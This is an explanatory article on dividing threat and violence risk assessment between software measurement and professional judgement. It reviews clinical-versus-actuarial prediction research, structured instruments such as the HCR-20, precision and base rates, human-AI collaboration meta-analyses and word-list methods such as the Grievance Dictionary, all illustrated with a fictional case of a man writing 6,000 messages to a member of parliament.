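# Hybrid human–machine risk assessment: machine measurement and professional judgement

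## How professionals assess risk, and where machines come in

Hybrid human–machine risk assessment divides work between software and a trained professional. The software searches a body of documents and measures features that bear on a possible harm, such as threats, mentions of weapons or a record of earlier violence, and the professional decides what those features mean for the case. Risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is, how serious it would be and what could prevent it. Police officers, psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers make such judgements routinely, and many now have more text than they can read. Their methods are decades older than the software. The psychologist Paul Meehl separated "clinical" from "actuarial" (statistical) judgement in 1954, and debates in the field still use those terms.

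### Six thousand messages by Friday

In a fictional case, a team of three threat assessors protects the staff of a member of parliament. On Monday morning the member's office sends the team 6,000 emails, social media comments and voicemail transcripts, all from one man over the past fourteen months. In most of them he complains about a refused disability pension. In several he mentions a rifle, and in one he asks which door the member uses after public meetings. In a few he describes Sunday lunches with a brother who seems to calm him down. The member speaks at a public meeting on Friday. Before then, the team has to say how worried it is and whether it recommends a conversation with the brother, a police visit, an officer at the side door, or nothing.

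At fifty words a message, the file runs to 300,000 words, which would take one person about twenty hours to read without a break. Rating the material also takes time. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) compared trained coders with a language model on a case file of only 2,850 words. The two coders took 3 and 2.5 hours to code it, and the model took under two minutes.

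The U.S. Capitol Police, who guard Congress, investigated 14,938 worrying statements, behaviours and communications in 2025, about 41 a day, up from 9,474 in 2024 (*USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026). Isabelle van der Vegt's thesis *Linguistic Threat Assessment* describes the volume of violent and extremist text online as too large to assess manually.

### Three ways of judging risk

An assessor using unaided judgement, also called "unstructured clinical judgement", reads what time allows, picks out what seems important and forms a view from experience. One member of the team might focus on the rifle, another on the question about the door. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, an article on the ethics of such assessments, credits this approach as flexible, quick and centred on the person. The drawback is that any structure varies between clinicians, and perhaps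 between two patients of the same clinician.

Threat assessors vary in the same way. Van der Vegt, Bennett Kleinberg and Paul Gill gave thirteen of them, with an average of 18 years' experience, the same anonymous threatening letter and asked how they would assess it. The assessors differed greatly in the cues they noticed and the conclusions they drew, according to the researchers' *Linguistic threat assessment*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats.

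The actuarial method removes that discretion. Its developers study people whose later conduct they know, find the characteristics associated with violence and give each a fixed weight. The assessor scores the person item by item under strict rules, adds up the points and looks up the corresponding risk in a table. Insurers work in much the same way, and neither they nor the assessor need a theory of why a characteristic is associated with the outcome. The best-known forensic example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose developers want it to replace clinicians' existing practice rather than supplement it.

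The team has little to gain from actuarial tools. *PROTOCOL: Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, the plan for a systematic review of the subject, says that scholars of violent radicalisation have largely overlooked or discarded them. This is probably partly because there are so few cases. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill had only about 25 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists in their database, too few to fit a dependable formula.

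In structured professional judgement, the assessor considers a fixed list of risk factors but does not combine them with a fixed formula. With the HCR-20, a widely used instrument of this kind, the assessor rates each of twenty risk factors as absent (0), possibly present (1) or definitely present (2). The ratings are not meant simply to be added up, because the instrument's developers think that an assessor may reasonably conclude from a single factor that someone is at high risk.

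No scoring rule covers the steps after the rating. The assessor considers which factors matter for this person and writes a "formulation", an account of how and why the person might become violent. From the formulation, the assessor draws up a plan for managing the risk and gives a summary judgement, typically low, moderate or high. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, which sets out these steps, also reports the criticism that assessors combine the rated factors informally to reach the formulation.

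Validated instruments of both kinds predict violence about equally well, so the choice between them tends to depend on the purpose of the assessment. In treatment settings, clinicians usually prefer structured professional judgement because individual factors help them plan care, but the discretion it allows can also introduce bias and make assessors less consistent, as *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* (2026) explains.

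### Measurement and combination

All three methods involve measurement and combination. Measurement means establishing whether, or how strongly, a defined feature is present in the material. Combination means weighing the measured features to reach a conclusion about risk.

In the pension case, measurement covers questions such as how many messages mention a firearm, when the first of these arrived, whether any message states a threat, whether the man asks about the member's movements, and whether he wrote more often after his appeal failed. The answers are in the 6,000 messages, and two careful readers who use the same definitions should reach the same answers.

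Combination begins when the team considers what the answers mean together. The rifle, the lost appeal and the question about the door could point to preparation, or to an angry man who hunts and wants to speak to the member after the meeting. The team must also judge whether the brother's influence outweighs the rest. A checklist cannot settle these questions by itself. An article for CREST on the skills of threat assessors points out that some factors matter only alongside others, some outweigh or neutralise others, and some are relevant in just one case.

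Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide the process more finely. Someone has to choose the risk factors, measure them, combine the measurements and produce a final estimate, and the methods differ in how many of these four steps they govern by rule:

- Unaided judgement has rules for none of them.
- A standard list of risk factors, used as a memory aid, governs the choice of factors and nothing else.
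- The HCR-20 governs choice and measurement.
- Two further instruments, the Classification of Violence Risk and the Level of Service Inventory, also fix how the scores combine, but their developers advise a professional to review the result, since a rare circumstance that no instrument lists may matter in a particular case.
- The VRAG governs all four, and its score ends the assessment.

A person can still carry out a step that has rules. With the HCR-20, the assessor does the reading and rating, following instructions for how to rate each factor. A hybrid arrangement goes further by giving some or all of the measuring to software, while a person still combines the results.

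That boundary is easy to cross without noticing. A program that counts 31 messages mentioning a rifle is taking a measurement. If it scores the man 74 out of 100 for dangerousness, it has combined evidence into an overall assessment, even though it used only his words.

The FBI's national tip line offers an example of each. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bureau's chief AI officer, Jacqueline Maguire, said in October 2024 that the line received four to five thousand calls and emails a day, and that AI flagged indicators in phone calls while a human assessed every tip. That is mostly measurement, although Maguire also spoke of using AI to prioritise the workload. By May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), Patel, the bureau's director, was describing tools that transcribe and summarise each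 call, compare it with other open threats and give every tip a "lead value", so that the calls with the highest values reach examiners' attention. Patel did not explain how the tools arrive at the value, but ranking tips by how threatening they are involves weighing one thing against another, and the tools do this before an examiner acts on the tip.

Neither half of the work is inherently a job for professionals, and one experiment suggests that their skill is uneven. In *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues gave three fictitious cases to 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 laypeople. Participants rated how far each of the 57 pieces of information in the cases raised or lowered the risk. Professionals and non-professionals disagreed about whether the information raised or lowered the risk for only two of the 57, both of which concerned contact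 between a violent partner and the victim. The groups' ratings of overall risk differed only in the case about partner violence, which professionals rated as less dangerous.

Professionals agreed more with one another. On a nine-point scale, their ratings of an item had an average standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 1.48 among students and 1.75 among laypeople. They also asked for more relevant information when given the chance. The cases were invented and had no true outcome, so the experiment cannot show that anyone was right. It does indicate that experience helped more in knowing what to look for than in judging a fact they had been given. This is a reason for the team with the 6,000 messages to have an assessor as well as a programmer decide what the software should search for.

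Other professions divide the work in a similar way. In legal document review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, software ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the lawyers decide what their client must hand over. In child protection, software combines information from administrative records into a score for a report of suspected abuse or neglect, and a social worker decides whether to open an investigation. In mental health care, software searches years of clinical notes for mentions of self-harm, violence or missed medication, and a clinician decides what they mean for the patient.

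### Who assesses, and from what

In *A Survey of Risk and Threat Assessors*, Salman and Gill (2020) questioned 41 professionals about this work, recruited through four associations of threat assessors. The respondents came from law enforcement, mental health and forensic psychology, and intelligence and security, and 44% had more than ten years' experience. Only 16 had used a terrorism risk assessment tool, and another 21 had seen or heard of one. The tools they recognised most often, the TRAP-18 and the VERA, both follow the structured professional judgement model.

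The respondents thought that specialist assessors, mental health professionals, police officers and intelligence analysts could all assess risk. They suggested between one and ten assessors per case, and most favoured two or three.

Most also recommended assessing the person face to face. Yet of the sixteen with direct experience of terrorism assessments, most had worked remotely, from case files and other information. An assessor who never meets the subject depends on what the documents contain and on finding it there, so a search tool has most to offer in this situation. US schools, by contrast, rely on conversation. In most of them, threat assessment teams interviewed the student and witnesses and checked disciplinary records in every case, but looked at social media less often, according to 2025 Secret Service figures reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.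 Software that searches files will miss what a teacher says in such an interview unless someone writes it down.

Most respondents did not support using algorithms to replace human decision-making, according to the researchers' summary for CREST. The sample was small, however. The 41 respondents were members of professional associations with an obvious interest in the matter, and they answered before language models came into common use. The finding also concerns only replacement, so it is unclear whether the same people would object to software that counts the references to a rifle and leaves the conclusion to them.

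### Counting what the software finds

Suppose the team's software flags messages that seem to bear on risk, and suppose that a patient colleague later reads all 6,000 to check. The counts, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Relevant to risk | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 48 | 102 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 5,838 | 5,850 |
| Total | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are relevant (60 of 6,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant (48 of 150, or 32%). Recall is the share of relevant messages that the software flagged (48 of 60, or 80%). The team now has 150 messages to read instead of 6,000, but about two thirds of them are irrelevant. The 12 relevant messages that the software missed will go unread, and the one about the door could be among them.

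Accuracy alone would not show this. The software sorted 5,886 of the 6,000 messages correctly, about 98%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 99%.

A base rate of 1% is plausible. In *Tick tock traitor*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reports using language models to search roughly 800,000 posts for violent rhetoric against 26 US public officials. The models identified about 8,500 instances, or about 1%. The true rate depends on how many instances they missed and how many they flagged wrongly.

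The same software's precision depends on the base rate. If 10% of the man's messages had been relevant, and the program had caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the rest, its precision would have been about 84%. A vendor's precision figure from one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where relevant material is rarer.

Base rates matter for people as well as for messages. The team would like to know how many men who write like this ever attack anyone, and how common each warning sign is among those who never do. If a bitter grievance against an official is as common in the general population as among attackers, finding one in the file does not change the estimated risk. Such figures have been scarce for violent extremism, and Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) set out to develop some in *The Base Rate Study*. Without them, the team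 has to judge how unusual the man is, even with a perfect count of his grievances.

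## Deciding which steps the machine should take

The team with the 6,000 messages plans to let software count the references to rifles and side doors, and then to judge their combined significance itself. Research going back to Meehl's 1954 book gives a reason to think these roles should be reversed. When people and formulas have combined the same information to predict how someone will behave, the formulas have usually done at least as well. Experts can be good at noticing and rating things but poor at combining the ratings, which is the step the team wants to keep for itself.

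### The evidence for formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of statistical and expert prediction back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, age and earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable, giving each equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. By 1954 Meehl had about twenty such comparisons, and the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in every one.

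In a later parole study, a formula predicted outcomes much better than interviewers did, but still weakly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe 743 decisions by the Pennsylvania parole board in the late 1970s. An interviewer first rated each prisoner's prospects, and the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers' ratings were useless as predictions. Their highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A formula using only three facts, all of which were also available to the interviewers, reached 0.22. These were the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules.

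The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers because nobody could observe how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved outside. The board refused parole in about 15% of cases, presumably including many that the interviewers had rated worst. Dawes and colleagues accept that critics can raise a doubt like this about any single study, but reply that critics need a new explanation for each one, usually without data, while the results are consistent across studies.

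An interviewer does two jobs, drawing facts out of the prisoner and weighing them. The psychologist Jack Sawyer separated the two in 1966, in a review of 45 studies called *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*. He sorted methods by who or what gathered the information, and by who or what combined it. The core of his table looks like this, with examples added:

| | A person combines | A formula combines |
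|---|---|---|
| **A person gathers** | An interviewer questions a prisoner and gives an opinion | The interviewer's ratings go into a formula |
| **A machine or standard test gathers** | A psychologist reads a sheet of test scores and gives an opinion | The test scores go into a formula |

Sawyer also included rows for predictions that used both kinds of information. Formulas did better than people in every row, and they did best with both kinds. He suggested that clinicians might contribute most by putting their observations into a form that a formula could use. If software reads the messages and the team weighs the results, the arrangement belongs in the lower left cell. The cell beside it, where a formula weighs the results, has a better record.

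Hillel Einhorn argued for the upper right cell in a 1972 paper, *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*. He asked pathologists to examine biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had until then been untreatable. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features, then rated overall severity. Dawes and colleagues report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly, which means the pathologists had noticed useful information but failed to combine it well.

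Einhorn had experts make the measurements and a formula combine them, which is the reverse of the team's division of labour. In 1972 only an expert could read a slide or a threatening letter, so the expert had to do the measuring. Now that software can do some of the reading, that reason for including the expert is weaker, but the old evidence does not support having the expert combine the measurements instead.

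### Why experts lose information

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, traced part of the loss to inconsistency. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's eleven scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on those scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses, so each formula was a more consistent version of the psychologist's own judgement. When he checked both against the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they came from.

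The mathematics explains when this will happen. Measure accuracy as the correlation with the true diagnosis. Then:

- accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ
- accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible set of weights, and G is the correlation between that set's predictions and those from the psychologist's own weights. Rₛ measures how consistently the psychologist applies their own weights from case to case. C is positive if the psychologist's departures from those weights reflect insight, such as noticing a predictive combination of scores that a simple sum does not capture.

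For the typical psychologist in the study, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. The psychologist's Rₛ was 0.77, which reduced the 0.31 to 0.24. The departures from the formula contained some insight (C was 0.08), but it added only a little over 0.04, for a total of 0.28. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy more than insight raised it.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and imitating it with a formula did not improve accuracy further. Averaging cancels out much of the inconsistency that a formula removes. This supports having several assessors rate a case independently. Most of Salman and Gill's respondents favoured two or three assessors, which will cancel out less inconsistency than 29.

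The largest of the classic reviews pools 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis and success at work to violence and parole. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the difference was big enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the experts. The experts often had more information than went into the formula, and never had less. More training or experience made little difference, and the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove, David Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

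Formulas and professionals tied in nearly half of the studies, so "formulas are seldom worse" describes the finding better than "formulas are better". Grove and Meehl would still use the formula when the two tie, because it usually costs less. This argument holds only if a formula exists and a prediction is all one needs from the assessor, and critics usually dispute one of these conditions.

### The broken leg

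Meehl himself supplied the best-known defence of human judgement. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep the 84% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but when one occurs it decides the outcome. Each such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, so together they may affect a fair number of cases.

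Grove and Meehl reply that experts must tend to be wrong when they override a formula, since they so rarely outperform it in the studies. Suppose an expert and a formula make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80, so their scores on those 80 are identical. In the other 20, the expert sees something special and overrides the formula, and one of the two must be right. If the expert is right in 12 of the 20, the expert finishes with four more correct predictions than the formula, but with only 8 right, the expert finishes with four fewer. Experts may not notice that their overrides tend to be wrong, because they remember the cases in which they could have corrected the formula and forget those in which they would have introduced an error.

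Grove and Meehl point out a gap in the argument. Experts also disagree with formulas when they have no special fact in mind and are weighing the ordinary facts differently, or less consistently. Overrides based on a true broken leg could be right most of the time and still go unnoticed among these other disagreements. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high threshold for them.

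The team can limit overrides of the score to facts that, like a broken leg, anyone can verify and whose consequences everyone agrees on. If the team learns that the man with the pension grievance is in custody until Monday, it should not keep an officer at the side door on Friday, whatever his score. The brother's calming influence fails both tests, because the team inferred it from a few messages about Sunday lunches and people could reasonably disagree about how much a brother can do. It may still deserve weight, but it doesn't justify setting aside a well-tested estimate.

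The broken-leg problem also applies to measurement. Software that looks for a fixed list of indicators will not report a fact that nobody put on the list, and an assessor who sees only the software's output cannot know that the fact exists. Permission to override the software is of little use to that assessor, so somebody has to read some of the original messages.

### No formula to use

The debate about overriding formulas has little practical relevance for most threat assessors, because attacks are too rare to fit a formula to. Grove and Meehl concede that nobody can use a formula that does not exist, but they think people give up too easily. They argue that weights hardly need fitting, because equal weights do remarkably well as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Burgess's count of 21 facts worked this way. Goldberg's method does not need outcome data either. A team could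 rate a few hundred old cases, derive the weights implicit in its own ratings and apply them consistently to new cases.

Both suggestions are practical. In the experiment by Geurts and colleagues, professionals and laypeople nearly always agreed on whether a fact raised or lowered the risk, so a team could probably agree on how to score a simple count. But the team could agree and still be wrong about whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, and without base rates it cannot tell which factors only add noise. A formula built from a team's own ratings has a similar weakness, because it will repeat any misconception the members share.

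In both cases, there is no way to find out. Goldberg could show that his formulas beat the psychologists only because he had 861 diagnoses to check them against. Grove and Meehl recommend keeping a tally of hits and misses over a few hundred cases, which is easy when a quarter of parolees fail within a year. But if one in a thousand of the people a threat assessment team sees would go on to attack someone, the team would have about a three in four chance of seeing no attacks in 300 cases, in which case a useless formula would have the same perfect record as a good one.

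The lack of outcomes is a respectable reason to let people combine the information in threat assessment. But it also means that nobody can show that people do this well, so the reason is weaker than practitioners may like.

### Planning and answering for the decision

Clinicians and threat assessors often object that their job is to prevent violence, and that prediction is only a means to that end. Grove and Meehl reply that prevention involves prediction too. A team that sends an officer to talk to a man does so because it predicts that the visit will lower the chance of an attack.

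They are right about the logic, but the team needs a different prediction. An actuarial table estimates how likely people with a certain score are to become violent. The team needs to know how the risk would change if it spoke to the brother, or if two uniformed officers knocked on the door, which might calm the man or humiliate him. A formula for that would need data on what happened to similar people after each kind of response. Comparing experts' and formulas' forecasts from the same file doesn't test how well either predicts the effect of a response. So the reply shows that the evidence is limited, but not that people choose interventions well.

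Prevention also makes it harder to judge how accurate predictions were. Dawes and colleagues mention a study of violence on a psychiatric ward in which staff may have looked like poor forecasters because they took precautions with the patients who worried them. They treat this as speculation, but anyone monitoring a threat assessment team will face the same problem. When a worrying man does nothing after a police visit, the team may have misjudged him or stopped him.

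A person can be accountable for a decision without doing the weighing, which answers the remaining objection to using a formula. Someone has to answer for the decision, explain it to the person it affects and correct it if it is wrong. A formula can do none of these things, but a person can take responsibility for adopting it and for acting on its result. A simple formula is also easier to inspect than an expert's reasoning. The psychology department at the University of Oregon gave applicants for graduate study the formula it used for screening, along with the minimum score and their chances of getting in with various scores above it. Few committees could tell applicants as much about how their members think. Some people complained of "dehumanization", according to Dawes and colleagues, while the professors thought they were being unusually open.

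Accountability is therefore a reason to have a named person who decides and a method that others can examine. It is also a reason not to rely on human judgement that the assessor cannot explain, or on software too complex to explain.

Some practitioners try to avoid the dispute by saying that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl object that if the formula predicts an applicant will do well and the committee predicts the opposite, the committee still has to admit or reject the applicant. Showing experts the formula's answer and letting them adjust it doesn't seem to help either. Dawes and colleagues found that, in the few settings researchers had tested by 1993, people who did this performed worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants picking the winners of a baseball award had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than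 those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

The team's plan avoids this problem as long as the software only measures. A count of messages about rifles cannot contradict an opinion about the man, because the two are about different things. The problem returns if the software also produces a danger score, since that score could contradict the opinion.

### Where structured judgement stands

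Most of this research compares formulas with experts who combine facts as they see fit. Teams that use the HCR-20 or the TRAP-18 follow a more structured process, so the classic results may not fully apply to them.

Structured and actuarial instruments predict violence about equally well. In a 2011 review, Skeem and Monahan cite a comparison of nine instruments, including the HCR-20, and call them essentially interchangeable. The instruments' accuracy, measured by AUC, ranged from 0.65 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that an instrument gives a randomly chosen person who became violent a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. All nine instruments ranked such pairs correctly about two-thirds of the time.

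Much of a formula's advantage over unaided judgement may come from asking the same questions every time, which structured judgement also does. But a researcher can score the HCR-20 by adding up its twenty ratings, which turns it into a formula with equal weights and leaves out the assessor's final judgement. If that total predicts as well as another formula, the result is good evidence for the list of factors but poor evidence for the assessor's final judgement.

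Even so, if two methods predict equally well and one also yields a formulation, a team that has to make a plan soon has good reason to prefer that one. Grove and Meehl's rule of choosing the cheaper method when two are tied makes sense for admissions offices, but less sense here, where the team has to write the plan whichever method it uses.

### What happens when people work with AI

The older studies tested formulas, most of them simple. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools experiments in which people worked with generative AI, such as language models. Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two conditions) from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

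To divide up the work, it matters how the combination compares with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. On average, it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

That second figure rests on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, and excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to 0.20. The benchmark is also harsh, because researchers identify the stronger partner after the event, and if the two are close, chance helps decide which one does better. A police force choosing a system in advance does not have that knowledge. Still, the same researchers found the same pattern in 2024 across 370 effect sizes, with a benefit of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better partner. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven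 Frontier*, caution that most experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers, so the figures describe an older kind of collaboration. But the pattern persists in the newer analysis of 171 effect sizes, which excludes simple predictive models and shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

When the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the combination gained more over people alone (p = 0.005) and compared more favourably with the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The team plans a similar division of labour, but this finding does not prove that the plan works.

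Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, for good reasons. Whether an experiment divided the labour was not randomly assigned, so those that did may also have used easier tasks, stronger AI or more motivated participants. The researchers cannot separate these influences because they analysed each characteristic on its own. They also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. Under the standard correction, a p-value of 0.031 would not be significant even with only two tests. "More favourably" may also mean only a smaller loss, so the finding does not show that dividing the labour outperforms the better partner alone. It also does not identify which parts should go to the machine.

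The analysis also suggests that working with AI helped people much more when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. AI's lead appeared clearest in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something. These results don't support the assumption that the machine should do the clerical work and leave the decisions to people.

### A system that also judges

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for banks that goes further than the team plans to. It splits the assessment of a customer into two steps and gives both to machines. First, ordinary program code calculates indicators from regulators' guidelines, such as a cash deposit of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more. A language model called Jev then uses the indicators, the customer's profile and a summary of the account to estimate the probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk and the probability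 that the customer is high-risk. Multiplying the two gives a score, and analysts review the customers with the highest scores first.

The designers use code for the first step because Jev becomes less accurate and more expensive when it has to read long records and do the arithmetic itself. They use a model for the second step because a fixed count of indicators ignores circumstances. Two loan applicants in their data had each triggered one indicator, a late instalment, so a count would treat them alike. One was a labourer who had been in the job for a year and had paid 5 of 19 instalments late. The other had worked for the state for 13 years and had paid 1 of 34 late. JevRisk scored the first at 0.187 and the second at 0.010, and only the first had trouble repaying.

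| Test (AUC) | Counting indicators | JevRisk | Best trained formula, about 1,000 labelled cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Money laundering | 0.830 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Loans, Home Credit | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.640 |
| Loans, Lending Club | 0.574 | 0.651 | 0.630 |

Without any labelled cases to learn from, JevRisk did roughly as well as statistical models trained on a thousand. This challenges the idea that only a person can weigh indicators in context when there is no data to fit a formula. With enough labels, the trained models outperformed it. On money laundering, the best of them reached 0.957 after training on 38,712 customers. Where outcomes are plentiful, Meehl's finding that statistical formulas match or outperform human judgement seems to apply to language models too.

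JevRisk's most impressive score, 0.923, comes from synthetic money-laundering data in which the correct answers are a bank's own risk ratings. The score shows that JevRisk can reproduce those ratings, but not whether the ratings identify launderers accurately. On the loan data, which record real repayments, its accuracy falls to between 0.63 and 0.65. Yang and colleagues did not compare the system with human analysts or test what analysts decide after seeing its scores.

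An analyst still decides whether to decline a loan or monitor a customer more closely. But if the analyst can review only the top 5% of the list, the model's weighing of the evidence has already decided most cases, because the analyst will never consider the rest. An auditor can trace every indicator to a guideline or a stated threshold, but no one can trace the model's judgement this way, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unexplained. The model is more sensitive to context than a published points table, but the bank can no longer say exactly why one customer outranked another.

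### A test for each step

None of this evidence supports a general rule that machines measure and people decide. It supports asking the same questions about every step:

1. Could two careful people follow written instructions for this step and reach the same answer? If so, software is a candidate, and the team can check its answers against theirs.
2. Will events show, often enough to count, whether the answer was right? If so, test a formula, the staff and the two together on the same past cases, and give the step to whichever does best. Testing only the staff with and without the software is not enough, because it cannot reveal that the software would have done better alone.
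3. If events will not show it, can people at least do the step in a structured way, with a fixed list, independent ratings and written reasons? A simple count with equal weights is a useful companion. When it disagrees with the team, the team should be able to say why.
4. What could whoever does this step overlook that would change the result, and who is going to look for it?

For the man with the pension grievance, the answers might come out like this:

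| Step | Can anyone check the answer? | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to look for | Only in part, against research and past cases | Assessors, with a programmer |
| Find and date every mention of a firearm | Yes, by reading a sample | Software |
| Decide whether an ambiguous message is a threat | Partly, by comparing independent readers | Software proposes, an assessor confirms |
| Look for decisive facts that are not on the list | Yes, once someone has found them | An assessor reading original messages |
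| Judge how likely an attack is | Hardly ever, because attacks are so rare | Assessors, rating separately before they confer |
| Choose between the brother, the police visit and the side door | Rarely, because nobody sees what the other choices would have led to | Assessors, who answer for the choice |

In child protection, the machine could take over the step in the fifth row from social workers. An agency with tens of thousands of past reports can see which families came back to its attention, fit a formula to those reports, and compare the formula's predictions with those of its own social workers. If the formula is more accurate, the agency needs a better reason for leaving the estimate to social workers than that they have always made it.

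## Turning signs of risk into features a machine can find

Before running any software on the 6,000 messages, the assessors and the programmer have to write down what it should look for. "Mentions a firearm" is easy to define, but "fixation", an intense preoccupation with a person or a cause, is harder because an assessor recognises it from the whole correspondence and may not be able to point to it in any one message.

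### From a concept to a count

To count fixation, the team must choose a sign that is visible in the text. It might count messages about the member personally (family, home, habits, character) and leave out complaints about the pension decision. It must also choose a unit and a period. The researchers who interviewed thirteen threat assessors for CREST sorted the linguistic cues they used into what people write, how they write it, and how both change over time. Fixation falls mostly in the last group. If personal messages rise from 5% of the total in the first month to 40% in the last, a single count for all fourteen months would hide the rise.

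Even then, the team has measured only a sign of fixation. The man may have started writing about the member's character because nobody in the office answered his letters.

Dehumanising language needs a different kind of care. Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2022), in *Is There a Language of Terrorists?*, define it as viewing others as less than human, for example by comparing them with animals, and list words such as "dog", "creature" and "breed". But the man may own a dog. The definition therefore has to cover who the word refers to, and it helps to write down the near misses too:

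| Concept | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising language | Calling people vermin, parasites or animals | The man's own dog; "I worked like a dog" |
| Interest in reaching the member | Asking where the member will be, or which door the member uses | Asking when the office is open |
| Fixation on the member | Remarks about the member's family, home or character | Complaints about the pension decision |

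A human reader can use these definitions as easily as a programmer can, so the team can later compare the reader's results with the software's. Some techniques preserve more of a definition in the software than others.

### Word lists

A program using a word list counts how often the listed words occur in a text and divides by the text's length. *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of such lists built for threat assessment. In an online survey, 21 experts with an average of 16 years' experience described what they look for when judging whether the writer of a text will act on a threat. Their answers produced 79 categories, and the lead author kept the 22 that a list of words could represent, including planning, weaponry, desperation, fixation and grievance.

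The cut removed some categories that matter to assessors. One was "Mentioning target", which was dropped because the relevant words differ from case to case. In the pension case, it would have covered the question about the door.

Thirteen doctoral students then wrote down every word that each category brought to mind, 1,951 in all. Software added related words from a lexical database ("dagger", "machete" and "shiv" for "knife") and, for each word, the ten others that occur in the most similar contexts, which brought the total to 24,322. On a scale from 0 to 10, 2,318 people recruited online rated how well words fitted their categories, and every word received at least seven ratings. The researchers dropped words that most raters did not know and merged related forms, such as "friendly" and "friendship", which left 20,502 entries. For their own tests they used only the 3,643 with an average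 rating of 7 or more.

A word is therefore on the fixation list because members of the public thought it suited the label, and nobody checked whether fixated people use it. Van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know, for example, whether jealous people use more of the words on the jealousy list.

Some lists may not capture a single concept. If the words on a list reflect one underlying concept, they should tend to occur in the same texts. Cronbach's alpha is a standard measure of this tendency, with 1 as a perfect score. The 22 lists averaged 0.30, with fixation at 0.18 and grievance lowest at 0.15. Psychological tests usually aim for 0.70, but word lists should be expected to score lower because writers rarely repeat a point in several different words. LIWC, a general-purpose dictionary that psychologists have used for decades, averaged 0.34.

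To test whether the lists detect violent writing, the researchers cut 22 manifestos by lone-actor terrorists into 4,572 excerpts of 100 words and compared them with posts from ordinary blogs and forums. The excerpts scored higher on 21 of the 22 categories, especially words about soldiers and weapons. The exception, fixation, was slightly more common in the ordinary posts, perhaps because its list includes "watch", which bloggers might use when writing about television.

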